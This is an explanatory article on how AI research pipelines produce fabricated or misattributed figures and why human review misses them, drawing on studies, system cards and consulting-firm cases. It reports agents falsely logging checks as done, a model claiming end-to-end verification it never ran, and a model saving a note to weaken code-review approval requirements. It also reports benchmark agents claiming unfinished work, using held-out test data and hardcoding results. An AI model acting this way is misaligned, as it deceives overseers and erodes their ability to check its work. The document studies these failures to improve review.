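# Fabricated statistics in AI-generated research summaries, and why human review misses them

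## What counts as a fabricated figure, and how a research pipeline is built

Fabricated statistics in AI-generated research summaries are numbers that look like findings but did not come from any source document, calculation or experiment. They are one kind of hallucination, a fault of language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines AI hallucinations as outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. The fault matters more as organisations hand over whole research tasks, from the first search to the finished text. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, point out that a human analyst can answer questions about a report, whereas people who read an AI system's report often never look at the code, logs or files behind it. Even a human reviewer who reads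 every line attentively can approve a false number, in large part because of how these summaries are produced.

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which word comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. It can use only the text it is currently processing, called its context window, and the patterns and facts it retained from training. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) similarly defines agents as models that use tools in a loop. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, connects the model to its tools, runs each search or calculation, and passes the result back as text. A multi-agent pipeline combines several agents, in sequence or under a coordinating agent, so that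 each works from what others wrote. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input.

### A simple pipeline

Suppose a housing charity wants a summary of what research has found about grants for home insulation. A plain five-stage pipeline would divide the job like this:

| Stage | Receives | Hands on | No longer has access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The charity's question | A list of documents, often with short excerpts | Anything the search engine did not return |
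| Extraction | The documents, or the parts that fit | Notes such as "gas use down 14% (2022), 9% (2023)" | Search results that nobody opened |
| Analysis | The notes | Averages, differences, comparisons | The tables and footnotes around each number |
| Drafting | The notes and the results of the analysis | Paragraphs of prose | The documents, and often the working behind each result |
| Editing | The draft | The finished summary | Everything except the draft |

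The editing agent can check little more than whether the text is consistent with itself. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a very similar pipeline for company filings, with a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. Each agent received only its predecessor's text, and the reviewer had no source documents.

Commercial systems are less linear. In the one Anthropic describes, a lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, each with its own context window, which search in parallel and condense what they find. A separate citation agent then receives the report and the source documents, but it uses the documents only to locate passages to cite, not to redo calculations. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, model such systems as repeated loops of planning, searching and summarising, so an error in one round's summary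 can affect the next round's search.

Handoffs also lose material that they appear to keep in the table above. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses computer faults. Its harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before they reached the model, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window. The harness cut results at a fixed length, so anything near the end of a long result was lost. In another batch of runs, 98 of 554 worker agents passed nothing on, which looked as if they had found nothing. This is one harness in one technical domain, but two of the seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues inspected truncated tool output in the same way.

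Notes written from other notes do worse than notes written from the full record. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had agents learn 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. A chain of eight agents, each inheriting a 300-character note, learned less than a single agent that kept its whole history. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost in the note. When each writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Game rules are very different from statistics, but a drafting agent that summarises an analyst's summary of an extractor's notes is in much the same position as the eighth agent in the chain.

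### Fabricated, misattributed and unsupported figures

Suppose the charity's main source is an evaluation with a single table, which shows that participating households cut their gas use by 14% in 2022 and by 9% in 2023. The evaluation doesn't mention money. If the summary reports that households saved $310 a year, and no other source or calculation yields that number, it is a fabricated figure, meaning a number in a report that didn't come from any source, calculation or experiment behind the report. If the summary reports that gas use fell by 14% in 2023, the 14% is a misattributed figure, meaning a real number from the sources or files that the report assigns to the wrong quantity, year, experiment or run.

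The term "unsupported figure" covers both. It means a number that the evidence given for it does not bear out. The $310 and the 14% for 2023 are both unsupported. An unsupported figure can still be true. Households may really have saved $310, but the summary gives no reason to believe it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues make the same distinction between numbers that an agent never produced and numbers that it produced for something else. In the sample they labelled, about four in five unsupported numbers were produced for something else. Searching the files for "310" exposes the fabrication, but searching for "14" finds a match, so the wrong year goes unnoticed. To tell whether a number is supported, a reviewer needs its provenance, the record of which source, calculation or run it came from.

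Usage varies between papers. Zhan and colleagues use "misattribution" for cases where an agent cites a document that does not support the claim, even if another document it retrieved does. A misattributed number may therefore be correct, with only the citation wrong.

Many legitimate numbers appear in no source. *CHI* (2026), which proposes an index for scoring summaries, accepts rounding, unit conversion and values calculated from the source, such as a half-year total of $2.5 billion from quarters of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion. The charity's summary could properly report that the saving shrank by five percentage points. For rounding, the index allows a relative difference of 5%. This tolerance is convenient for automated matching but is a poor rule for a human reader, since it would also accept 51% where the source has 49%.

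### Five ways a bad number gets in

An agent that cannot read a source may invent the missing figure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool that returned nothing usable. For example, a model asked for a bank balance might receive a garbled value and answer "$4,182.30" instead of reporting that the value was unreadable. When the tool returned an explicit error, the model (Gemini 2.5 Flash, under a prompt typical of deployed products) gave no dishonest answers. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, including refusals that gave an invented excuse.

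Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found the same pattern across four agents. The agents admitted failure in 78% of runs when a tool denied permission outright, but gave a confident wrong answer in 38% of runs when it returned partial data as though it were complete. This is a problem for search because, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) observes, a search tool cannot detect that it has failed, so it has no error to report.

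A figure can be mislabelled even when nothing in the pipeline fails. The extraction agent may read the neighbouring column, or write "14%, 9%" without the years and leave the drafting agent to assign them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that in machine-learning research, an accuracy score can be real but come from a different model, a different portion of the data or a different random seed (the starting number that determines a run's random choices).

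A calculation can also be correct when its input is false. Singh and Pawar illustrate this with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The researcher agent enters $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion, and the analyst agent calculates an 8.3% annual rise. The writer agent attributes the rise to supply chains, and the reviewer agent approves the result as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". Anyone who repeats the calculation from the agents' notes will get 8.3% again.

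One of the agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested received a truncated file with half the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000. The true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication, but under the definitions used here it is a misattributed figure, because the agent calculated it from the rows it had.

An agent can also turn a vague phrase into a precise number while drafting and editing. An evaluation's "most households were satisfied" becomes "68% of households were satisfied" in the summary. By then the agent is polishing prose with no document to consult, and a specific figure makes for a better sentence. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models. When summaries included outside material, human writers had more often added it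 deliberately as context, while models had more often fabricated it, even though the instructions for four of the five datasets forbade additions. The comparison covers all kinds of claims, so it does not show how often the additions were numbers.

The last route runs through the coordinating agent, which may pass on a sub-agent's claim as though somebody had checked it. For example, a sub-agent finds the 9% on a blog, with little evidence for it, and enters it in a field marked "finding". *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *confidence laundering* for cases like this, where a shaky result takes on a clean form and later components rely on it because of that form. In the paper's tests, sending a numerical uncertainty score downstream with the answer helped only slightly. The uncertainty behind the answer was recoverable at 0.667 with the score and 0.618 without it,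 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A fuller remedy is to make each agent pass on a claim's source and support status. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures whether agents do this, by comparing each output with the record the agent received. It does not check again whether the claim is true, so if the extraction agent put the wrong year on the 14%, later agents could pass on that year with its source and support status, and the comparison would not catch the error.

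### Why a model guesses instead of leaving a gap

In several of these cases the agent could have written "not available". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace models' reluctance to do so to two stages of their development. The first is the initial training on text. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so if a birthday appears once or never in the training text, the model can only produce something in the right format. In a simplified setting, they prove that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A survey percentage is more like a birthday than like grammar, because the value is hard to learn even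 though the sentence around it is easy.

Language models are then scored on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average and an abstention scores zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. If a wrong answer lost *L* points, guessing would raise the expected score only when *p* exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. Developers choose between models partly on these scores. On one factual test, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

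Training creates similar incentives. *KARL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) with a plain right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy but entirely suppressed abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes work by Yin and colleagues in which training on school mathematics without tools made models more likely to hallucinate when a suitable tool was missing.

This account fits the unreadable source and the hardened phrase well. It explains misattribution less well, because there the agent had access to the right number but put it in the wrong place. The habit of guessing can also be changed. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to declare, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. At least in that setting, much of the guessing seems to happen because the model has not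 been given a way to report that it found nothing.

### Two distinctions about review

Review by eye means reading a document for plausibility and consistency without opening its sources. Checking against the source means tracing a number back to its origin and confirming both the value and its label. People call both "review", and a sign-off sheet rarely records which one the reviewer did.

Reviews also differ in timing. An intermediate review looks at work in progress between stages, while a final review looks at the finished text. Either can be done by eye or against the source. Glancing at the extraction notes and finding them tidy is an intermediate review by eye. Tracing the 8.3% in the finished summary back through the draft, the calculation and the notes to the filing is a final review against the source, and it takes far more work than comparing the notes with the filing at the start.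 Singh and Pawar also found that errors become harder to detect as they move down the pipeline. If a review step is still officially part of the process but people skip it or approve the work without examining it, it is a lapsed check.

Reviewers can catch false sentences reasonably well by eye, because a false sentence can contradict something they know or the paragraph before it. False numbers are harder to catch because they usually do neither. "Gas use fell by 9%" and "gas use fell by 12%" are equally believable, and an expert in home insulation could rule out 90% but not 12%.

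Singh and Pawar saw this when they altered figures and asked several language models to flag suspicious claims without access to any source. The models caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages, many of which had become implausible, but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. The Boeing figure was off by 12.8%, well within the normal range for the industry. A person without the filing lacks the same information the models lacked. Looking for inconsistencies helps little once later stages have built on the false number, because the growth rate and the explanation then agree with it.

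Good prose may make the problem worse, because readers can mistake it for a sign of care. In a study by Liu and colleagues, human raters scored summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher than human-written ones for coherence but lower for faithfulness to the source.

Expertise alone doesn't ensure that reviewers catch fabrications. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scholars assessed AI answers to questions about research papers. The answers were full of invented citation details, which the scholars rarely caught. One did so by chance after noticing errors in their own name. Another answer cited page 13 of a ten-page article, an error that a reviewer would be unlikely to notice without opening the article.

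## Case reports of false figures that passed review

AI agents that check one another's work can approve a false figure as readily as people can. Failure-First, a research project that tests AI models for safety problems, discovered this in its own records and published an undated account. The account covers only one project, but unlike most case reports, it traces the error from the first entry to the correction.

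### A count that several agents "verified"

Failure-First keeps its test results in a database and has language models grade them. The agents that help to run the project work in separate sessions and share information through text files. One file, CANONICAL_METRICS.md, holds the official counts under a line that reads "Last verified", followed by a date. Another, AGENT_STATE.md, holds notes that agents leave for one another. When somebody finally compared the official counts with the database, all three were wrong:

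| | Metrics file | Database | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded results | 17,311 | 10,944 | 58% too high |
| Ungraded results | 220 | 6,342 | 97% too low |
| Models | 146 | 144 | 1% too high |

Going by the file, grading was almost finished, with about 1% of results left to do. In reality 37% had no grade.

An agent first obtained the graded count by querying the database, although Failure-First couldn't establish in which session. Agents in later sessions updated the file without running a new query. They copied the old number, moved the "Last verified" date forward and added phrases such as "verified against DB". At least one agent compared the number with AGENT_STATE.md, which held the same number because an earlier agent had copied it there from the metrics file. The two files agreed, so the agent recorded a successful check.

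The project's human operator found the error by querying the live database. Until then, the agents had let the check lapse, entering a new verification date each time without doing the step. A careful reader of both files would have missed the error, because the files showed a recent date, matching numbers and a history of confirmations, all produced by copying.

The first agent most likely counted all the results and labelled the total "graded", rather than inventing the number, although Failure-First describes the numbers as hallucinated. The two groups in the database add up to 17,286 results, only 25 fewer than the 17,311 that the file listed as graded. Nobody can confirm this explanation without the original session, and it doesn't account for the 220 ungraded results.

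The difference affects which remedies would work. Failure-First proposes that agents attach a hash of the query (a short fingerprint computed from it) to every number, so that a repeated hash would expose a copied check. But an agent that actually reran the query would produce the same hash, and if the query counted the wrong thing, rerunning it would return the same wrong number. To catch a mislabelled total, a reviewer has to read the query and compare it with the label.

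Failure-First also suggests giving verified figures expiry dates and requiring agents to run a script that compares the file with the database before they change the date. Its simplest proposal is that agents' notes should distinguish "I queried the database and got X" from "CANONICAL_METRICS.md says X". This seems to best address what went wrong, because an agent that had only read the file would have had to say so or make a specific false statement about a query.

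The project's own instructions may have encouraged the copying. For efficiency, they included the rule "If a deterministic path exists, do not explore." To an agent following that rule, querying a database for a number already in the official file could seem like wasted work. Failure-First compares its agents to the Arthur Andersen accountants who audited the energy company Enron and relied on what managers told them instead of examining the transactions.

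Failure-First sells services based on its research, so it has some incentive to present the problem as general. It also concedes that one case cannot establish how often this happens, and that smaller errors might go unnoticed for longer than this one did. Its count of models was off by only two, and probably no one would have questioned that number.

### Unverified claims by Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic has looked for similar failures in a much larger sample of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is the document in which the company describes its tests of what was then its most capable model. Before the release, Anthropic's staff used a nearly final version for their daily research and engineering. The company searched 886 of these uses for cases where the model fell short of a competent human researcher, and published the size of five groups of problems:

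| What the model did | Uses, out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details that it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

These counts are rough. Anthropic had Claude find the problems in the transcripts, using prompts that asked for clear and fixable mistakes, or for mistakes that would surprise or concern colleagues, so subtler errors may not have been counted. The counts also cover every kind of claim, and Anthropic doesn't report numerical claims separately. Still, outright invention was much rarer than guessing or claiming a check that had not happened, and it was also the rarer fault in the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled.

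In Anthropic's most detailed example, a staff member had just switched on a software change and asked the model to monitor it. About six minutes after the first data arrived, the model reported that the release looked healthy, with an error count of zero. An hour later it still found no reason to switch the change off. It had been searching the logs for the name of one error, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names.

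The model estimated in a table that the incident had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, but the true number was about 1 million. The model had relied on a log entry that requests normally produce. Requests that hung until the user gave up, or until they reached a one-hour limit, never produced a normal entry, so the count left out many of the worst-affected requests.

Both of the model's figures seem to have been misattributed rather than invented. Zero was the count for one error name, but the model presented it as evidence that there were no errors at all. The estimate of 37,000 to 54,000 apparently described the requests that had left a normal entry, but the model presented it as the size of the whole incident. Anyone who repeated the model's searches would probably have got the same results. The range made the estimate look more careful, but it reflected only the uncertainty within the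 data the model had and didn't account for the missing data.

In the same session, the model repeated a subagent's claim that a third type of error was part of the incident, without checking it. The user replied that this was a "weird thing to get for this incident". The model looked again and found that the alert had fired at 21:34, about three and a half minutes before the change went live, so the change couldn't have caused it. The subagent had reported that the alert came about four minutes before the change, so the model could have ruled out the link from that report alone.

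The user caught this error by eye. Later in the session, the model remarked that the user's doubts had exposed a real error for the third time. This is good evidence that review by eye can work under favourable conditions. The user knew the system and what sort of error the change might produce, and could question the model while the logs were still available. Someone who receives a finished research summary usually has none of these advantages.

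In another example, the model edited a workflow for revenue reports and told the user that it had "verified end-to-end" that the workflow ran. It had only checked the workflow's structure and permissions offline, without running it. The user ran it immediately and got an error message. A false claim like this is soon discovered in software, because somebody runs the program. But if an agent falsely writes in a research summary that it has checked a percentage against the original survey, no error message alerts the reader.

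An example from security testing is closer to what happens in research. The model was looking for bugs in a new system for storing credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to other services). One possible bug was that two stored credentials with the same name could get mixed up. The model opened a test session to investigate but did nothing in it. It then wrote in its findings that the choice between the two was "indeterminate", and that one customer's requests could use another customer's credentials. When the user asked whether there was any proof, the model found that the test session contained no activity. The word "indeterminate" had suggested that somebody had observed unpredictable results. The empty session could also have misled a reviewer who checked only that a test session existed.

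The model also tried to reduce the amount of review. Anthropic requires two approvals for changes to its code that an agent wrote, and the model was helping to merge such a change. In an earlier session, it had saved a note to always name the human user as the author, because that lowered the requirement to one approval. It tried to follow the note, but a permission check stopped it. The case involved no false figure, but it shows that an agent can also weaken review by saving a shortcut in its notes, which can affect every later session that reads them.

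It is difficult to tell whether newer models do better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives no comparable counts. It describes the model's weaknesses as more modest than those of some earlier models, but lists these among the main ones: the model "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts", exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. In automated behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it had completed a task. On factual questions it had to answer from memory, however, it attempted more answers than Mythos 5 and got more wrong as well as more right.

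The September card also points to a change in the kind of error. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on biology found that it almost never fabricated citations any more, but occasionally misrepresented what a real paper had found. Anthropic notes that catching this takes familiarity with the field. These errors are harder for reviewers to catch because anyone can search for a title to find out whether a paper exists, but checking whether it supports a claim requires reading and understanding it. The problem apparently persisted in November, when the card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reported that the model still invoked literature "with only shallow contextual relevance".

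### False figures in consulting firms' reports

Published documents contain much less information about how an error arose. A reader can see the wrong figure but can't tell whether one agent, several agents or a person with a chatbot produced it, or which reviews took place before publication. The cases below therefore show that false figures can get through a large firm's publication process, but not which step failed.

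The known cases are also a skewed sample, because they include only errors that somebody caught. GPTZero, which exposed most of them, sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, and its write-ups end by promoting that software. It uses an automated system to find public reports by large consulting firms and scan them for references that don't seem to exist, so a false figure with a sound reference, or with none, would not attract attention by itself. The write-ups don't give the number of reports scanned, so they can't be used to work out how common such errors are.

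#### EY Canada on loyalty programmes

In late 2025 the Canadian branch of the accounting and consulting firm EY published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes, credited to two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero published its investigation of the report, *Chasing the Hallucinations* (Ogale, Esau and Cui, 2026), on 14 May 2026.

EY's report uses the figure $200 billion in two different ways. In the executive summary, it is the value of the whole global market in loyalty points, of which customers leave 30% to 50% unused. On page 10, it is the value of the unused points alone. The two can't both be right, because a $200 billion market would have only $60 billion to $100 billion in unused points. For the unused points alone to be worth $200 billion, the whole market would have to be worth $400 billion to $667 billion.

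EY cited a different source for each version. GPTZero could not find the Forbes article cited for the first, although an article from 2020 uses the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy". The 2022 McKinsey report cited for the second doesn't exist. GPTZero traced this reference to a post on Financial IT, a small British website, published six months before EY's report. The post claims that more than $200 billion in points "sit idle each year" and lists the same nonexistent report under the same title.

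So the person or AI that wrote EY's report may have copied the second version, including both the number and the invented reference, from a blog. This resembles the false input that Singh and Pawar traced through their pipeline, except that here the error would have passed between two organisations. A reviewer who checked the report against the blog would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, they would have had to look for the McKinsey report itself.

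On page 6, EY cites Paystone, a payments company, for the claim that 72% of loyalty programmes have reported theft or fraud. On page 11, it cites Forter, a company that sells fraud prevention, for the same figure. Both companies did publish the number, but it seems to come from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. The percentage may well be accurate for that year, but EY's readers had no way of knowing that it was about eight years old.

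The other percentage is an 89% rise in fraud attacks on loyalty programmes. On page 6 it is the increase since 2019, and on page 11 it is the increase from 2018 to 2019. A real index published by Forter partly confirms the version on page 11. The version on page 6 is a clear example of a misattributed figure, and it makes an old one-year change look like a trend that continues to the present.

Unlike most false numbers, these were ones a reviewer could have caught by eye, because each contradicts another page of the same document. But neither page looks wrong on its own. The reviewer would have needed to remember exactly what the $200 billion on page 4 meant when reaching page 10, and where the 72% on page 6 came from when reaching page 11. A reviewer who listed every number with its meaning, period and source would have found all three contradictions without opening any references. Reviewers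 who divide a document by chapter, or read it over several days, are likely to miss such contradictions.

GPTZero also judged 16 of the report's 27 references to be hallucinated, according to *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* on the accounting news site Going Concern. That article began with a press release from a communications firm working for GPTZero. GPTZero's commercial interest is a reason for caution about its broader claims, such as how much of the text a machine wrote. That interest matters less for the contradictions, which anyone with a copy of the report could confirm. Information Age reported that EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published.

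#### KPMG on agentic AI

KPMG, another of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. The report summarises an annual study of customer experience and describes how companies in different countries use AI agents. In a second investigation, also titled *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero examined the report's 45 references. Only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 pointed to a real source but gave the wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to match to any source.

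An inaccurate reference doesn't necessarily mean that the claim beside it is false. GPTZero also compared the claims with the 33 sources that it could identify, and its results for each reference add up as follows:

| Does the source support KPMG's claim? | All 33 identifiable sources | The 5 accurate references |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12 | 1 |
| Partly | 7 | 2 |
| No | 14 | 2 |

Most of the fully supported claims came with a faulty reference, and only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim. Five is a very small sample, and one of the two failures may just be a misplaced footnote. Even so, the table shows why checking references is a poor substitute for checking claims. A reviewer who looked up all 45 titles and approved the ones that existed would have approved four claims that had partial support or none.

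Most of the unsupported claims were descriptions, not numbers. For example, KPMG wrote that Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, uses AI agents to analyse data in real time. The matching press release is about Verbund's investment in the Swedish start-up Qurrent and doesn't mention AI agents. For its claims about AI agents at the railway company JR East, KPMG cited a press release from 2019, years before such agents were on the market. GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agents, and that the tool supplied them whether or not the sources contained any. This is plausible, but GPTZero inferred it from the finished text.

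At least one case study also had a problem with its numbers. KPMG's user figures for the healthcare company Doctolib seem to date from 2022. Doctolib now claims 90 million users and 500,000 healthcare professionals. If the older figures were correct at the time, a 2025 report misdates them by presenting them as current.

The most widely repeated number in the report is harder to judge. The report cites "KPMG research" for its claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI "as their top investment priority". In KPMG's own survey of chief executives, published in the same month, 71% consider AI "a top investment priority", up from 64% in the previous year's survey. GPTZero treats the mismatch as suspicious but accepts that there may be an innocent explanation. The wording suggests one. More executives will call AI *a* top priority than will call it *their* top priority, so the percentages may come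 from different questions. KPMG has not shown what supports the 55%, so an outsider can't tell whether it is fabricated, misattributed or correct.

Other evidence supports GPTZero's main findings about this report. The *Financial Times* verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. KPMG withdrew the report after several organisations described in it objected, according to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*. The organisations included the bank UBS, Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and the UK's National Health Service. They could recognise false claims about themselves without looking up references, and a KPMG reviewer could have used that knowledge by sending each case study to its subject before publication. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the references or claims, but it has no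 direct evidence of what the firm's reviewers did.

#### PwC and Deloitte

GPTZero has since found similar faults at a third large firm. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* describes four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026, with fake footnotes and claims that nobody could verify. The *Financial Times* also confirmed these findings. According to the news digest AInauten, one traffic safety statistic appears three times within two pages, with a different source each time, which closely resembles the case of EY's 72%. AInauten is a secondary source, so this detail needs confirmation, but a number whose source keeps changing is one of the few warning signs that readers can spot without outside help.

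In May 2025 the government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page Deloitte report on subjects including virtual care and how to retain health workers. The problems in it were mainly with references. That November the Independent, a local news outlet, found that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and credited real researchers with work they hadn't done, as Fortune (2025) reported. Some of these papers were used as evidence in cost-effectiveness analyses. An invented reference can distort the figures in such an analysis, because it combines estimates from earlier studies. If one of those studies doesn't exist, the result isn't properly supported, even when every calculation is correct.

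### How long the errors lasted, and where they went

Outsiders found the errors in all of these published reports, and for three of them the dates give a rough idea of how long the errors stood:

| Report | Published | Errors exposed | Delay | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, health workforce | May 2025 | November 2025 | About 6 months | Journalists at the Independent |
| EY Canada, loyalty fraud | Late 2025 | May 2026 | About half a year | GPTZero |
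| KPMG, agentic AI | October 2025 | By June 2026 | About 8 months | GPTZero |

KPMG's end date is the date of OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents. The delays are weak evidence of how difficult the errors were to find. GPTZero had set up its scanning system only a few months before the EY investigation, so the errors in that report may have lasted half a year only because nobody was looking. PwC's oldest report had been public for at least a year. At Failure-First, one database query was enough to find the errors once somebody thought to run it.

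In the meantime, the *Canberra Times* cited EY's report in an article that ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers, and trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered KPMG's. Some of that coverage repeated the 55% figure. Withdrawing a report does not correct these articles, and a researcher who finds the same percentage in several of them may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The agents at Failure-First made much the same mistake when they compared two files that shared an origin.

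AI systems also pick up the false figures. GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes on average to detect loyalty fraud, and all three drew on false material from EY's report. ChatGPT and Gemini also cited KPMG's report. A search agent can work correctly and still return such a report, and an extraction agent can then copy the number accurately and cite the right page. A reviewer who checks the cited document will find the number there, published by a well-known firm.

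## Audits that compare agents' reports with their own files

Outsiders who read a consulting firm's report can find its errors but can't see how they arose. An AI agent that carries out a research project on a computer leaves a much fuller record, including the code it wrote, logs of what ran, and files of results. In an audit, a person or another language model checks whether those files support the numbers in the agent's finished paper. The auditor looks for each number in the files, then checks that it measures what the paper claims, for the same experiment, model and run.

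An auditor can check every paper in a batch and work out how often errors occur, which someone collecting case reports cannot do. The main drawback is that these papers report computer experiments, so error rates may differ for summaries of published documents.

### Nine agents and fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a demanding benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. To create the tasks, the researchers asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to the scientists' own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and submitted a paper with its code and logs for each problem, for a total of 135 submissions. The agents had no time limit, and their instructions included a rule that numbers in the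 paper must trace to an entry in the logs.

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked as an agent and could inspect the files. It graded every submission four times against a list of integrity criteria. A submission passed a criterion if at least three of the four gradings were favourable, and it had to pass every criterion to pass the integrity check. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. GPT-6 Astra itself wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. The other six agents had no passes.

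The 114 failures fell into seven overlapping groups:

| Problem | Submissions, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| Agent used data reserved for the final test during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Wrong results for the method used as a comparison | 15 |
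| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

This test is strict, because a paper fails if it misses even one criterion. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, the number of passes rose from 21 to 31. The six agents with no passes still had none, so the strict pass mark explains some of the better agents' failures but not those of these six.

Lee and colleagues also read the working records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, but its launch script left out four of them. The model then wrote a program to look for missing runs and gave it the launch script's list instead of the original plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agents at Failure-First made a similar mistake when they compared two files with a shared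 origin. An intermediate reviewer who saw "41/41" would have had little reason to look further.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

The 85 submissions with contradicted numbers could contain invented results, mislabelled results or both. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the benchmark's public files to find out which was more common. They first re-analysed, criterion by criterion, all 540 of the judge's gradings, four for each submission. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code, 38% of those on whether reported numbers traced to recorded results, and about 1% of those on whether results had been typed directly into the code. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

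Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. For each claim, the annotator saw the passage and the three closest matches from the agent's result files, and could also open other files.

| Label | Claims |
|---|---|
| Traceable: the files give this value for this quantity | 158 |
| Wrong source: the files contain the value, but only for something else | 47 |
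| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a claim: a chosen setting, or an error in extracting the text | 45 |

Of the remaining 53 unsupported figures, 47 (89%) came from the wrong source. The sample deliberately included extra claims that looked easy to trace. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated the share at 81%.

One paper gave 0.045 as the error of the agent's new method, but in the files this was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for the new method, but that score belonged to the older method that the new one was supposed to improve on. Elsewhere, an agent presented the result of a single run as the average of three.

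The labels seem fairly reliable, although both annotators co-wrote the study. They agreed on 45 of the 48 claims they both labelled. Before that comparison, the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules, and without those revisions they would have agreed on 41. The first annotator also relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels. Five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the original labels may have missed some misattributed figures.

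A more serious problem is that an invented figure may match a number in the agent's result files by chance, since those files can contain thousands of numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by slightly changing the final digits of real claims, and 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number could therefore easily have ended up under "wrong source" instead of "not found". For instance, one paper reported that a method increased the size of a quantum circuit by a factor of 1.57. The only match in the files was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds, and the agent is unlikely to have taken the figure from there.

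Alfaqeeh and colleagues found only a few such matches with unrelated lines, and most of the patterns they describe look like real mix-ups. Still, the true share of invented numbers could be higher than one in five. It could also be lower, since an agent may have calculated some of the six missing numbers without saving them or quoted them from earlier papers. I trust the finding that misattribution is common more than the exact split.

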